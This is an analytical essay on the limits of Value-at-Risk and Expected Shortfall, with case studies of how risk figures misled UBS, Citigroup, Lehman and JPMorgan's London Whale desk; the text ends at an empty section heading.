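One-day Value-at-Risk (VaR) leaves out the risk that a bank can't sell its holdings quickly. Suppose a bank owns $500 million of a bond with a one-day VaR of $5 million, and can sell only $10 million a day without moving the price much, so it needs 50 days to sell everything. Even if it sells evenly and the price changes are independent from day to day, its VaR over the whole period is about $21 million, roughly four times the one-day figure. If it has to sell faster, its own sales will push the price down. A stake ten times as large can therefore cost far more than ten times as much to sell. For this reason, some economists reject positive homogeneity, the requirement that a risk measure increase in proportion to the size of the position.

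New products are a problem for Value-at-Risk because they have no price history. The bank has to use the history of something similar, and its choice can determine the result. For a newly created AAA tranche, for example, it might use the past prices of ordinary AAA bonds, which had been very stable. UBS relied on such a rating for its super senior positions and later lost a lot of money on them.

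VaR also leaves out the risk that other traders create. Daníelsson and colleagues contrast a VaR model with a weather forecast. A forecast does not change the weather, but if many banks forecast higher risk and sell in response, prices fall further. In normal markets, buyers and sellers with different views roughly balance each other. In a crisis, banks with similar models and limits may all want to sell at once, and past data are a poor guide to this because they come from a time when the banks behaved differently.

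Daníelsson and colleagues' main example is the dollar's fall against the yen in October 1998, from 131 yen to 112 in two days. Many banks and hedge funds had borrowed yen at low interest rates to buy dollar assets. After Russia's default weakened the dollar, they tried to close these positions at the same time, and their automatic orders to sell at set prices made the fall steeper. The crash of 1987 was similar, in that many institutions followed the same strategy of selling futures as shares fell. Daníelsson and colleagues also describe simulations in which VaR rules stop the traders more willing to take risks from buying when others have to sell. In some of these simulations, the market collapses when it would have survived without the rules.

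These examples show the danger of everyone making the same trade, but neither the yen trade nor the 1987 strategy depended on VaR. Economic models differ on what VaR itself contributes. Basak and Shapiro found that investors with VaR limits make share prices more volatile in falling markets and less volatile in rising ones. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, built on the same model and found that such investors usually reduce volatility, although in some cases they make extreme losses more likely. VaR limits can plausibly make a crisis worse, but there is no good estimate of how much.

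### Taleb against Jorion

Nassim Taleb, then an options trader, attacked VaR several years before most of this research. In *The World According to Nassim Taleb* (1996), an interview with the trade magazine Derivatives Strategy, he objected to treating finance as a branch of engineering, arguing that engineers can capture physical relationships very well, while models in the social sciences rest on strong assumptions. He thought a misleading instrument was worse than none, because a pilot with a faulty altimeter will trust it and crash, while a pilot without one will look out of the window.

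Philippe Jorion, a finance professor who had written a leading textbook on VaR, replied in the same magazine in 1997. In *Risk2* (Jorion, 1996), he had already examined the error from estimating VaR from a limited sample of prices, and had still called the measure indispensable. He thought banks should use VaR together with other methods, such as stress tests, and should know how large the error might be.

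Jorion argued that this error was tolerable because volatility is much easier to estimate than average return. Simple statistics support him. If a portfolio's daily standard deviation is 1%, a year of data gives its average daily return to within about 0.06 percentage points, an error usually larger than the average. The same data give the standard deviation to within about 0.045 points. On the $1 billion portfolio used earlier, that error would change a VaR of $16.4 million by only about $0.7 million. Jorion also believed that VaR would have exposed the risks that bankrupted Orange County in California in 1994 and cost Procter & Gamble heavily in the same year. Banks used VaR widely, and calculating it made them look at their risks methodically.

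Taleb (1997) answered these points in *Against Value-at-Risk*. He wrote that volatility itself varies too much for any estimate of it to be reliable, and that the statistical models meant to track its changes had failed in many dealing rooms. In portfolios of 75 securities, he had often seen moves of seven standard deviations or more in quiet markets. Under the bell curve, a loss that size should occur on one trading day in about three billion years. He blamed the troubles of Orange County and Procter & Gamble on too much borrowing, which he said simple arithmetic could have revealed. VaR's popularity did not reassure him, because banks often made the same mistakes together, as they had with loans to Latin America.

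Taleb had a deeper objection to learning about crises from past data. People adjust to the last crisis, so the next one looks different. Bonds rallied sharply in the crash of 1987, and traders who expected the same in 1989, including Taleb, lost money. In his view, adding the latest disaster to the model's data was like building a Maginot line. He also argued that securities do not end up in a bank's portfolio at random. If a bank suddenly starts buying a lot of Mexican securities, the sellers may know something about a coming devaluation that is not in the price history.

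Taleb wanted banks to suspend VaR. He wanted risk managers to describe specific situations instead, such as a $150,000 loss if two securities reached certain prices, and to leave out probabilities until they could estimate them properly. He was not impressed by a manager whose methods work "on average", because the aim is to survive. He mentioned a Chicago trader who made $8 million in eight years and lost $80 million in eight minutes. He also expected bankers to use VaR as an alibi, telling shareholders and taxpayers after a disaster that they had done their homework.

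Later evidence supports Taleb on extreme losses, since one of the banks that Berkowitz and O'Brien studied lost about sixteen times its VaR in a single day the year after he wrote. He went too far on volatility, though, because their simple GARCH model forecast it reasonably well. His alternative, a list of situations, would show the $990 million loss on the insurance contract, which VaR would miss, but it gives directors no obvious way to set one ceiling for thousands of positions. Because the list has no probabilities, nobody can check it against a year of results either.

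By Taleb's account, he and Jorion agreed on many of the main points. Both knew VaR was an uncertain estimate and wanted to look at crisis scenarios. They differed over whether people who received a VaR figure would remember its limits.

### Expected Shortfall and its critics

Expected Shortfall deals directly with the size of extreme losses. At confidence level c, it is the average of all the VaRs from c upwards:

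ES(c) = 1/(1 − c) × ∫ VaR(u) du, for u from c to 1

The insurance contract that showed no loss at 99% VaR has a 99% Expected Shortfall of $890 million. Because Expected Shortfall averages the losses beyond the cut-off, a trader can no longer hide a loss by moving it there.

Critics of Expected Shortfall reply that it is harder to backtest than VaR. A bank can check VaR by counting the days when losses exceed it. To check a 97.5% Expected Shortfall, the bank has to judge the average size of about six losses a year, and one very bad day can dominate that average. Statisticians can also score VaR forecasts with a formula that gives the best average score to a forecaster who reports the true VaR. No such formula exists for Expected Shortfall alone, although there is one for VaR and Expected Shortfall together.

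Expected Shortfall also relies on few observations, and those are the most extreme ones. How much this matters depends on the market. If the $1 billion portfolio's returns follow the bell curve, a 97.5% Expected Shortfall calculated from 500 past days typically misses its true value by about $1.4 million, slightly less than the $1.7 million for a 99% VaR. Under the fat-tailed distribution used earlier, the typical miss is about $5.9 million, against $4.3 million for VaR. Expected Shortfall is therefore less reliable than VaR in fat-tailed markets, the kind for which banks need it.

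Finally, Expected Shortfall is still one number, so very different risks can look the same. A 2.5% chance of losing $40 million and a 0.1% chance of losing $1 billion both give a 97.5% Expected Shortfall of $40 million, though the smaller loss might mean a bad quarter and the larger one might end the bank. An average also can't include a risk that was never in the data. Expected Shortfall is a better measure than VaR, but a board that switched to it would still need to ask most of the same questions.

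### What the capital rules require

After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee decided to replace VaR in its capital rules. It published the new standard, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), in 2016 and revised it in 2019. Banks that use their own models must calculate a 97.5% Expected Shortfall instead of a 99% VaR. For the $1 billion portfolio, the two are almost equal under the bell curve, with Expected Shortfall at $23.4 million and VaR at $23.3 million. Under the fat-tailed distribution, Expected Shortfall is $29.1 million and VaR is $26.2 million.

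The standard also covers some of the risks missing from the data. Banks must base the calculation on a period of market stress and assume it takes between 10 and 120 days to exit a position, depending on how easily it trades. If a price has too few real observations, the bank must hold separate capital against it, based on a stress scenario. The committee kept VaR for backtesting, which suggests it took the critics' point about Expected Shortfall seriously.

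Ten years later, the largest Western markets have still not put all of this into effect. The European Union has applied the other parts of the Basel III reforms since January 2025 but postponed the market-risk rules by two years. In June 2026 the European Commission adopted changes to those rules that would apply for three years from 1 January 2027. According to The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks*, these include a multiplier to offset the effect on banks that would otherwise need more capital. The changes take effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the member states object during a scrutiny period of up to six months. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* describes the same act as a three-year delay, and there may be little difference for a bank whose capital requirement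 would have gone up.

The permanent European rules are also unsettled. In May, Wilkes (2026) reported in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* that the Commission wanted to keep European banks on equal terms with American ones. By 3 December, Wilkes (2026) reported in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* that the Commission was likely to drop a rebate for the standardised approach, the fixed formula for banks that do not use their own models. Dealers wanted the formula to give them credit for spreading risk across different markets, which banks had also requested in 1993.

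The United States appears to have only a proposal, which its banking agencies issued in March 2026 after a first attempt in 2023. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) noted that the proposal set no deadline. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* explains that the market-risk rules would apply to banks with at least $700 billion in assets, those with at least $75 billion in cross-border activity, and others with large trading businesses. Until the agencies adopt a final rule, American banks continue to calculate capital from VaR.

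Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, set 1 January 2027 as the start date for most of its version of the reforms. In July 2025 it proposed delaying the part on banks' own models, which includes Expected Shortfall, until 1 January 2028.

Even where the rules take effect, many banks may never calculate the new measure to comply with them, because a bank that uses the fixed formula doesn't need it. Bautzer (2026) reported in October, in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*, that the Commission's temporary relief had done little to encourage European banks to use their own models. The American proposal also moves away from banks' own models, towards more standardised calculations.

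## What bank boards were told before the 2008 crisis

The 16 exceptions UBS reported for the third quarter of 2007 came as its leaders were discovering how much American mortgage debt the bank owned. By the middle of 2008, UBS had written down this debt and related assets by about $42.8 billion, far more than most of its competitors had. The Swiss authorities had to rescue the bank that October.

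Two documents describe how this happened. In April 2008 UBS published its *Shareholder Report on UBS's Write-Downs*, a summary of a longer account that its supervisor, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, had demanded. The Commission also made its own inquiries and published the results that September in *Subprime Crisis*. It agreed with UBS on every important point.

UBS and the commission both had an interest in what their reports concluded. According to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*, UBS's general counsel and internal audit department prepared the longer account, with help from outside lawyers and accountants. Internal audit had investigated the investment bank many times before the crisis but never warned about subprime securities. The commission admitted that supervisors had missed the danger too. It is also easier for a bank to admit ignorance than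 concealment. The figures in the two documents are probably sound, but their finding that nobody at UBS saw the problem needs more support than the bank's own account.

### What UBS owned

Subprime mortgages are home loans to borrowers with weak credit records. UBS bought securities backed by such loans, held them for a while in what bankers call a warehouse, packaged them into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and sold the tranches. The super senior tranches paid so little interest that few outside investors wanted them, so UBS kept them. It also bought $20.8 billion of them from other firms, according to a passage of the Shareholder Report reproduced in the financial journalist Salmon's *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*. By the summer of 2007 UBS had about $50 billion of super senior tranches. It eventually lost $21.7 billion on them, more than on any other type of asset.

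The remaining $21.1 billion came from two other businesses. One was Dillon Read Capital Management, an in-house hedge fund that UBS closed in May 2007. The other was the unit that managed the group's spare cash. In June 2007 that unit held $30 billion of securities backed by mortgages, car loans, credit card debts and other debts. Its traders assumed they could sell these within a month at an acceptable price, but they could not.

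UBS kept the super senior tranches because it could borrow cheaply. It had a high credit rating and lent to all its businesses at the same low internal rate, whatever they bought. A tranche only had to pay slightly more than this rate to make a profit. If the difference was 0.1 percentage points, $1 billion of super senior debt would earn $1 million a year, so a desk had to hold a lot of it to make a large profit.

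### Why Value-at-Risk showed little of it

UBS's risk figures went wrong in three stages, which a single super senior position of $1 billion can illustrate.

The bank's super senior tranches had no price history, so it first used their AAA rating as a substitute. Suppose the price of an ordinary AAA bond has a daily standard deviation of 0.05%. Applying that figure to the bank's position, and assuming normally distributed price changes, gives a one-day VaR of about $1.2 million at 99% confidence.

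But an AAA corporate bond and an AAA CDO tranche deteriorate differently. A company with a top rating usually gets into difficulty slowly, through its own mistakes. A CDO of mortgage securities depends on thousands of borrowers, and a fall in house prices can hurt them all at the same time. The lower tranches absorb the first losses, so the top tranche loses little value at first. As losses use up the lower tranches, the top tranche becomes increasingly sensitive to each further default. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission noted that UBS's internal auditors had made this point to a risk committee of senior executives while discussing the hedge fund's losses. The committee ordered an in-depth review of the investment bank's positions, but the review arrived after the crisis had begun.

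According to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, UBS's VaR and stress tests both relied on data from five calm years, and neither accounted for risks specific to the housing market. UBS had considered harsher assumptions for its risk models but rejected them as unrealistic.

In the last stage, UBS hedged its largest group of super senior tranches by buying protection against typically only the first 2% to 4% of losses. Statistical analysis of past prices had suggested that this would cover any loss the position could suffer. According to the Shareholder Report, which Salmon quotes, "the desk considered the position as fully hedged". In the bank's models, a fully hedged position had no net risk, so the VaR of the $1 billion position fell from $1.2 million to zero.

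UBS's super senior tranches eventually lost about 43% of their face value on average. On a $1 billion position, that is a loss of $430 million, of which protection on 3% of the position would have covered $30 million. The bank would have lost the other $400 million on a position that did not appear in its VaR.

For other tranches, UBS bought protection on the whole amount, often from monoline insurers, whose main business was guaranteeing bonds. This looked safer, but the insurers had guaranteed so much mortgage debt that they were likely to run short of money just when UBS needed to claim. UBS hadn't allowed for this connection either.

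Of these stages, the rating and the hedge did far more to hide the loss than the use of data from a calm period. According to the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), a comparison of eleven large banks and securities firms, most firms that recalculated VaR with data from the second half of 2007 got a figure 30% to 80% higher, and a few found that it at least tripled. Those increases are for whole firms, so they are only a rough guide to one asset. But even a tripling would have raised the VaR of the $1 billion position to just $3.5 million.

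VaR's failure to measure losses beyond the cut-off was therefore a secondary problem at UBS. The bank could have switched to Expected Shortfall and still reported no risk from these positions, because it excluded them as hedged before calculating either measure.

### How the positions disappeared from the reports

UBS staff left the super senior tranches out of important internal risk reports because they regarded the tranches as "VaR neutral". They also reported subprime holdings to senior executives only on a net basis, so positions that counted as hedged did not show up. Nobody produced a concise overview of everything the bank owned in this market. In August 2007 UBS had CHF 173.8 billion of investments that would gain if the American mortgage market rose and CHF 66.1 billion that would gain if it fell. Executives could not have guessed at amounts of this size from the net figures alone.

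Because of how UBS treated hedges, its reported risk could go down while it built up one of the largest mortgage positions in the world. Mortgage securities counted as risk while they were in the warehouse, where UBS did not hedge them. They stopped counting once the desk had turned them into a CDO, kept the top ("super senior") tranche and bought its 2% or 4% of protection. The people in charge believed that completing a CDO and keeping this tranche made the bank safer.

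A notional limit, which caps the amount a bank can own regardless of ratings or hedges, would have caught this. Most of the business lines had none. Fortune's *How UBS came undone* (2008) quotes the Shareholder Report's statement that "there were no aggregate notional limits" on the securities UBS held while preparing CDOs. The bank also had no firm limit on its total assets. Executives had discussed one since 2005, when they noticed how quickly the balance sheet was growing, but they preferred to try other methods first. A risk committee rejected hard limits as late as March 2007, and the bank introduced them only in the middle of that year.

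### What UBS's executives and directors saw

Senior executives at UBS received plenty of information, but until mid-2007 the internal reports on the CDO business were consistently optimistic. The reports mentioned the AAA ratings, the hedges and the supposed ease of selling the holdings. The managers of the bond business had noticed that American housing was weakening, yet at the end of May they wrote a paper that predicted considerable growth in securitization and called for much higher VaR limits. They did not show it to the investment bank's management committee.

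The UBS group's top executives relied mainly on stress tests rather than VaR. Stress tests are the usual remedy for VaR's weaknesses, but the bank's tests failed because they used the same historical data and optimistic assumptions as its VaR model. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission wrote that the bank's governing bodies had not challenged the scenarios enough.

The commission's public report contains less about the directors. They had set the investment bank ambitious targets for profit and competitive position while insisting that it be conservative about risk. Before the crisis, many managers did not see a conflict between the two. The directors did not know the extent of the bank's subprime exposure before August 2007, since the commission found that UBS as a whole did not. It is harder to establish how much they had asked about it.

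Below board level, a research group in the investment bank gave useful warnings. It published analyses of the subprime market and gave investors a presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?". From the beginning of 2007, the group questioned whether models could value subprime securities at all. The trading side did not act on this work. But the analysts hadn't expected AAA securities to lose value either, so a director who had read all their work might still have thought the super senior tranches were safe.

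### Whether UBS changed its VaR method

A press account from the time of the losses alleged that UBS's leaders had altered the bank's VaR calculation instead of questioning its growing mortgage investments. UBS did change the method, and explained in a description quoted in the account that it had added separate price histories for mortgage-backed securities, US agency bonds and securities backed by credit card debt and car loans. VaR fell sharply as a result, but the account's wording is unclear about whether it fell by 25% or to 25% of its former level.

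UBS's motive for changing its data is unproven. Using a product's own price history instead of a general substitute is normally an improvement, and UBS announced the change. The Swiss commission did not list it among the causes of the losses. But a reader who saw VaR fall might have concluded that the bank had become safer, when it had adopted more detailed data from an unusually quiet period and was buying more of the products that the data covered.

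### Citigroup's liquidity puts

Citigroup built up a similar exposure through a contract that did not look like ownership. *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), by the commission the US Congress set up to investigate the crisis, describes the arrangement. From 2003 Citigroup arranged CDOs whose top tranche was commercial paper, short-term debt that the CDO has to keep reselling as it falls due. To attract buyers, the bank added a "liquidity put", which let holders sell the paper back to Citigroup at face value if nobody else would buy it.

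Citigroup earned a fee for this promise, and before 2007 it seemed very unlikely that anyone would use it. When investors stopped buying such paper in the summer of 2007, Citigroup had to buy back about $25 billion of it. With the super senior tranches it had openly kept, the bank then had $43 billion at risk.

Citigroup's chief executive, Charles Prince, and Robert Rubin, a former US Treasury secretary who chaired the executive committee of the bank's board, told the inquiry that they learned of these positions only in the summer or autumn of 2007. The co-head of the investment bank recalled spending a small fraction of 1% of his time on the CDO business because it did not appear risky.

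Investors found out later still. On 15 October 2007 Citigroup's finance chief told analysts that the investment bank had about $13 billion of subprime exposure. According to the inquiry, a presentation to the board's audit and risk committee the same day listed both the $13 billion and, separately, the $43 billion. Citigroup did not disclose its total of $55 billion to the public until 4 November, when it also said it expected to write off $8 billion to $11 billion and accepted Prince's resignation. It later paid $75 million to settle the SEC's charge that it had misled investors.

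VaR played a smaller part at Citigroup than at UBS. Citigroup's mistake was to judge some exposures too safe to count and leave them out of the total it reported.

### Lehman's risk appetite

The investment bank Lehman Brothers used a broader single figure than VaR, which it called "risk appetite". This figure combined the possible losses from market movements, unusual events and the failure of trading partners, and the firm set a limit on the total. After Lehman went bankrupt in September 2008, the court appointed the lawyer Anton Valukas to investigate, and he traced the history of this limit in his *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010).

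Lehman raised its risk limit three times in a year, from $2.3 billion in December 2006 to $4.0 billion a year later. It had decided to invest more of its own money in commercial property, private companies and loans for corporate takeovers. In the second half of 2007, its risk figure was over the limit for months. Executives could have reduced the figure by selling assets, but these were hard to sell, and they raised the limit instead.

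A risk limit does not restrain a firm much if management can raise it whenever it gets in the way. It still has some use, because each increase should make somebody explain why the firm wants more risk. Lehman gave its directors such an explanation at the start of 2007, when it told them about its more aggressive strategy, but an increase is harder to defend when it follows a breach.

A larger flaw in Lehman's stress tests was that they left out the businesses in which the firm was expanding. Lehman ran the tests every month and periodically reported the results to its directors and regulators. But it had designed them for assets that trade regularly, and they excluded its commercial property investments, its stakes in private companies and, for a crucial period, its commitments to finance takeovers. When staff ran a broader test on the positions of April 2008, it showed a loss of about $13.4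 billion, of which only about $2.5 billion came from the assets in the ordinary tests.

Executives chose the limits and knew, or could easily have found out, what the tests covered, while the directors received summaries. A director who read that Lehman would lose $2.5 billion in a severe crisis could not work out that the real figure might be five times as large. Valukas criticised several of these decisions but did not find grounds to sue the directors over them. Lehman's limits were internal policies, and American law gives directors and executives wide freedom to take business risks that turn out badly.

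### Banks that did better

UBS, Citigroup and Lehman all suffered enormous losses, so these three cases alone cannot show whether more careful banks used different reports. The best comparison comes from the Senior Supervisors Group, whose members came from seven supervisory agencies in five countries. In November 2007 they interviewed senior managers at eleven firms that had come through the first months of the crisis with very different results.

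Almost all the firms used VaR, including those that avoided large losses, and most thought it had worked as expected. The successful firms used an unusually large number of other measures alongside it, such as notional amounts before and after hedges, several kinds of stress test, and detailed daily profits and losses. Their managers understood the limitations of each measure and could change its assumptions quickly when markets moved. Firms with heavier losses tended to depend on one method or a few, and to accept the results without much argument. Several had treated bonds matched with credit default swaps as having no net risk, much as UBS did with its hedged tranches.

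The more successful firms also distrusted credit ratings and employed people to examine the loans inside complicated securities. When they weren't sure what a security was worth, some ordered a desk to sell part of its holding to see what price it would get. Information also reached the top faster. At some firms, managers took their worries to senior executives in the summer of 2006, which gave those firms up to a year to sell or hedge while doing so was still cheap.

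One firm preferred a VaR at 95% confidence to the 99% that regulators used, because losses would exceed it more often and each time managers would have a reason to ask what had happened. This is a sensible use of the figure, and nearly the opposite of treating it as a maximum loss.

The comparison has weaknesses, some of which the supervisors pointed out. The Senior Supervisors Group described its findings as judgements, based mainly on discussions with the firms, and warned that the turmoil had not ended. Bear Stearns had to be sold within days of publication and Lehman failed six months later, so a firm that looked well managed at the end of 2007 might have looked badly managed a year later. The interviewers also knew which firms had lost money, which could have biased their view of how well each firm communicated. Eleven firms are too few to separate the effect of better reports from the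 effects of better managers or luck.

Goldman Sachs is an example of what the supervisors meant. In December 2006 its mortgage business lost money ten days in a row. The sums were small, but the finance chief, David Viniar, called a meeting of about 15 traders and risk managers. *Risk Mismanagement* (Nocera, 2009), an article in The New York Times Magazine, describes how they spent about three hours on a thick report of the firm's trading positions. They looked at VaR and other models, discussed how the market felt to the traders, and decided to reduce the firm's exposure to mortgages.

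A desk that is as likely to lose as to gain on any given day will lose on all ten days of a particular ten-day period only about once in a thousand times. A desk that normally makes money should have such a run even less often. The losses were therefore a signal, but one that could easily have gone undetected with a one-day VaR, because each loss was small enough to stay within the limit. However, Viniar told this story after events had proved him right, and nobody has counted the meetings at other banks that reached the wrong conclusion. The meeting was also between executives and traders who had the positions in front of them, and directors could not review every business in a bank this way several times a year.

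### The British reviews

Adair Turner, chairman of Britain's Financial Services Authority, repeated the older criticisms of VaR's short data windows and thin tails in the regulator's *Turner Review* (2009). He added that the mathematics had become too complicated for senior managers and boards to judge. He thought it gave them "false assurance" that they could ignore plainer signs of danger, such as rapid growth in lending and in the size of a bank's balance sheet.

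UBS executives saw the balance sheet growing and talked about limiting it, but they were slow to act. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission blamed the delay partly on overconfidence in the bank's other controls. UBS had also charged every business the same internal interest rate because people believed that its risk controls were sensitive enough without a price signal. The belief that the bank was already measuring its risks thus helped to discourage two cruder safeguards, a balance sheet limit and internal rates that varied by business. The commission was referring to the whole risk system, however, not just VaR.

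The British government asked David Walker, a former regulator and banker, to examine how banks were governed. His 2009 report, *A Review of Corporate Governance in UK Banks and Other Financial Industry Entities*, emphasised behaviour more than measurement. He thought outside directors had too often failed to challenge executives. He recommended that large banks have a separate board committee for risk, and a chief risk officer who was independent of the business and could go directly to that committee. He wanted outside directors of major banks to spend at least 30 to 36 days a year on the job.

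More time and a stronger risk officer would probably help directors ask better questions. But they might not have been enough at UBS, where the risk controllers shared the traders' belief that the super senior tranches were safe. A committee has little to challenge when even an independent officer presents the wrong net figure in good faith.

### Would boards have been misled anyway?

Boards may well have been misled even without VaR. Credit ratings misled people who had never used it, including many of the investors who bought CDOs. A simple list of UBS's assets would have shown $50 billion with the highest possible rating, which most directors in 2006 would have found reassuring. Prince told the American inquiry that it would not have helped him to hear that $40 billion of Citigroup's $2 trillion in assets had a one-in-a-billion chance of going bad. He had a point, because the estimate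 of the risk was wrong. A board that was told the full amount along with that estimate would probably have acted no differently.

UBS also had strong commercial reasons to keep going. It wanted to catch up with rivals in bonds, and 2006 had been a record year for its investment bank. In its Shareholder Report, quoted by Lanka Business Online, UBS admitted that its pay system gave staff "insufficient incentives to protect the UBS franchise long-term". In a later review of its mistakes, UBS described its growth strategy as badly planned, according to Swissinfo. It also said in that review that risk control had relied too heavily on statistical models and rarely questioned outside ratings.

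The Swiss inquiry found no evidence that UBS managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks just to earn bonuses, or that risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it. The bank's purchases support this conclusion better than its statements do. In the second quarter of 2007, when the market was already falling, UBS added to its holdings of super senior tranches, and its bond managers considered asking for higher limits so they could hold still more. People who foresaw the losses would be unlikely to risk their own jobs this way.

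Still, the risk figures did some damage of their own. The ratings explain why UBS thought each tranche was safe, but not why its executives had no idea how many it owned. VaR and the net reports showed $50 billion of a single product as almost nothing, which let the holding grow without reaching a limit. UBS's leaders were cautious about risks they could see, and before the crisis they repeatedly refused requests for higher limits and for particular takeover loans. At least some of them would probably have questioned the $50 billion, whatever its rating, if anyone had shown them the amount.

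Even after the losses began, UBS was reluctant to publish the face value of its super senior tranches. It told analysts on a results call that the number could be "very misleading" because it combined securities with different protection, maturities and legal rights. That is a fair objection to using face value as a measure of risk, but it does not justify keeping the number from directors, who could have compared it with VaR and asked why one was $50 billion and the other close to zero.

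## JPMorgan's change of model in January 2012

UBS's risk figures had barely reflected its super senior tranches. JPMorgan's VaR did rise as a large credit position grew in January 2012, and it exceeded two limits. The bank then changed the model, and VaR halved.

Two long reports describe what happened. The bank's Management Task Force, a group of its own executives and staff, published the *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* in January 2013. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* that March, based on internal e-mails, recorded telephone calls and interviews. The Senate investigators had no reason to protect the bank, but the London traders who ran the position declined to speak to them. Both reports therefore provide better evidence of what people wrote at the time than of what they intended.

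### A hedge that tripled in size

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. Most of the money went into fairly safe bonds. The CIO also held credit derivatives in its Synthetic Credit Portfolio, which was meant to pay out if companies ran into financial trouble and the bank's loans lost value. In late 2011 the portfolio gained about $400 million when the parent company of American Airlines went bankrupt.

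That December, JPMorgan's senior management told the CIO to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital the bank must hold. The simplest way was to close positions, but CIO staff estimated that this could cost more than $500 million. The traders added positions instead. They already owned protection on weaker companies, and they now sold protection on stronger ones, collecting premiums. If the prices of the two kinds of protection rose and fell together, a loss on one would roughly cancel a gain on the other, and a model would calculate a lower risk for the combined positions.

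The net notional amount of the portfolio grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March 2012. By then the CIO had sold so much protection that a general credit crisis would have cost it money, the opposite of what a hedge should do. The protection it had bought and the protection it had sold also did not move together. When Eastman Kodak filed for bankruptcy on 19 January, the portfolio lost about $50 million because the CIO had let some of its protection on weaker companies lapse.

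The trades were also too large for the market. Other firms noticed that one buyer was moving prices and bet against it. They nicknamed the trader, Bruno Iksil, the London Whale. On 23 March, Ina Drew, who ran the CIO, ordered him and his colleagues to stop trading. By then the bank could not close the positions cheaply, and the portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion by the end of the year.

### The limits and the new model

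The CIO had a VaR limit of $95 million, and the whole bank had one of $125 million. On 16 January 2012 both exceeded their limits, mainly because of the Synthetic Credit Portfolio. After the breach had lasted four days, risk staff notified Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and other senior executives. They added that a better VaR model was on its way and would lower the CIO's figure by about 44%.

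On 23 January Dimon replied "I approve" to a request for a temporary limit of $140 million for the bank. John Hogan, who had just become chief risk officer, also approved the limit, which was to last until the end of the month.

The bank's Model Review Group, which checks models before anyone may use them, approved the new model on Monday 30 January and allowed the CIO to apply it from Friday 27 January. The CIO's VaR for that Friday fell from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach without the CIO having to sell anything.

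Risk staff had proposed lowering the CIO's limit to $70 million once the new model was in use, but the bank left it at $95 million. Even $70 million would have been looser than the old limit. The new model gave half the VaR of the old one on the positions of 27 January, so an equally strict limit would have been about $47.5 million. The CIO would have exceeded that by 39%, as it did the $95 million limit under the old model. By leaving the limit unchanged, JPMorgan in effect doubled the risk the CIO could take without requiring an executive to sign a request for the increase.

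### How the bank built and approved the model

Patrick Hagan, a mathematician in the CIO, built the model. He was an expert in pricing derivatives but had never built a VaR model, and the Task Force thought he had too little help. He reported to Javier Martin-Artajo, who supervised the portfolio's traders and thought the existing model far too conservative. Martin-Artajo therefore managed both the trading that the limit restricted and the person redesigning the measure.

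The traders wanted a quick decision. On 23 January, the day Dimon approved the temporary limit, Hagan's superior e-mailed him, telling him to keep up the pressure on the reviewers. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* reproduces part of the e-mail from the Task Force's report. The Task Force found some evidence that the reviewers sped up their work, and thought they might have overlooked practical flaws as a result.

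The model ran on a chain of Excel spreadsheets, and someone had to copy data from one and paste it into the next by hand every day. The resulting figure fed into JPMorgan's overall VaR. The reviewers noticed the manual copying and asked the Chief Investment Office to automate it, but they let the office use the model in the meantime.

The reviewers had also seen little evidence that the model worked. They compared its VaR with the portfolio's gains and losses on only some of the trading days in a two-month period. Hagan told them that the CIO lacked the data to compare more days, and they did not object. Each day's VaR required data from 264 earlier days, because JPMorgan calculated it as an average of the worst 33 of them.

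Two months contain about 42 trading days. Even if the reviewers had used all of them, an accurate 95% model would have produced only about two exceptions, with a 12% chance of none. If the model's estimates were so low that losses exceeded them on one day in ten, twice the expected rate, there would still have been a 38% chance of three or fewer exceptions. The test could have caught a completely broken model but not one that seriously understated risk.

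The portfolio measured by the new model was also changing quickly. Any test that used the positions of late 2011 was run on a portfolio about a third the size of the one the CIO held by the end of March.

### The spreadsheet error

JPMorgan abandoned the model in May 2012, after the losses had become serious. The bank found the most significant error only after making that decision, according to a passage of the Task Force's report quoted by the podcast Dear Analyst.

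The model used daily changes in hazard rates, the yearly probabilities of default that market prices imply for borrowers. Hagan meant the spreadsheet to subtract the old rate from the new one and divide the difference by their average, but the formula divided it by their sum.

Suppose a company's hazard rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%. The correct calculation is

(2.2 − 2.0) / ((2.2 + 2.0) / 2) = 0.2 / 2.1 = 9.5%

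but the spreadsheet calculated

(2.2 − 2.0) / (2.2 + 2.0) = 0.2 / 4.2 = 4.8%

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so every change calculated with this formula was half its true size. The losses on the days that determined VaR therefore appeared to be about half what they had been, at least for instruments whose value moved in proportion to the hazard rate.

The evidence does not support attributing the fall in VaR from $132 million to $66 million to the error, even though that fall is also exactly half. The Task Force thought the error had probably lowered VaR but could not tell by how much. It did not know whether the formula had affected every instrument. The spreadsheet contained the same mistake in its handling of changes in correlation, which could have offset part of the effect.

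The new model also covered only the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, whereas the $132 million was for the whole CIO, which held hundreds of billions of dollars in bonds. Even if the error halved the portfolio's VaR, that alone would normally have cut the CIO's total by less than half. Some of the fall probably came from changes that Hagan made on purpose.

Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) treats the case as an example of a common problem, in which people mistype data or damage a formula while combining several files. That is a fair lesson for anyone who runs a model in Excel. Dear Analyst called the case "the $6.2B Excel error", which overstates the spreadsheet's role. The error helped to remove a warning, but JPMorgan lost the money on credit derivatives, which its traders had started buying before the spreadsheet went into use.

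### The case for a new model

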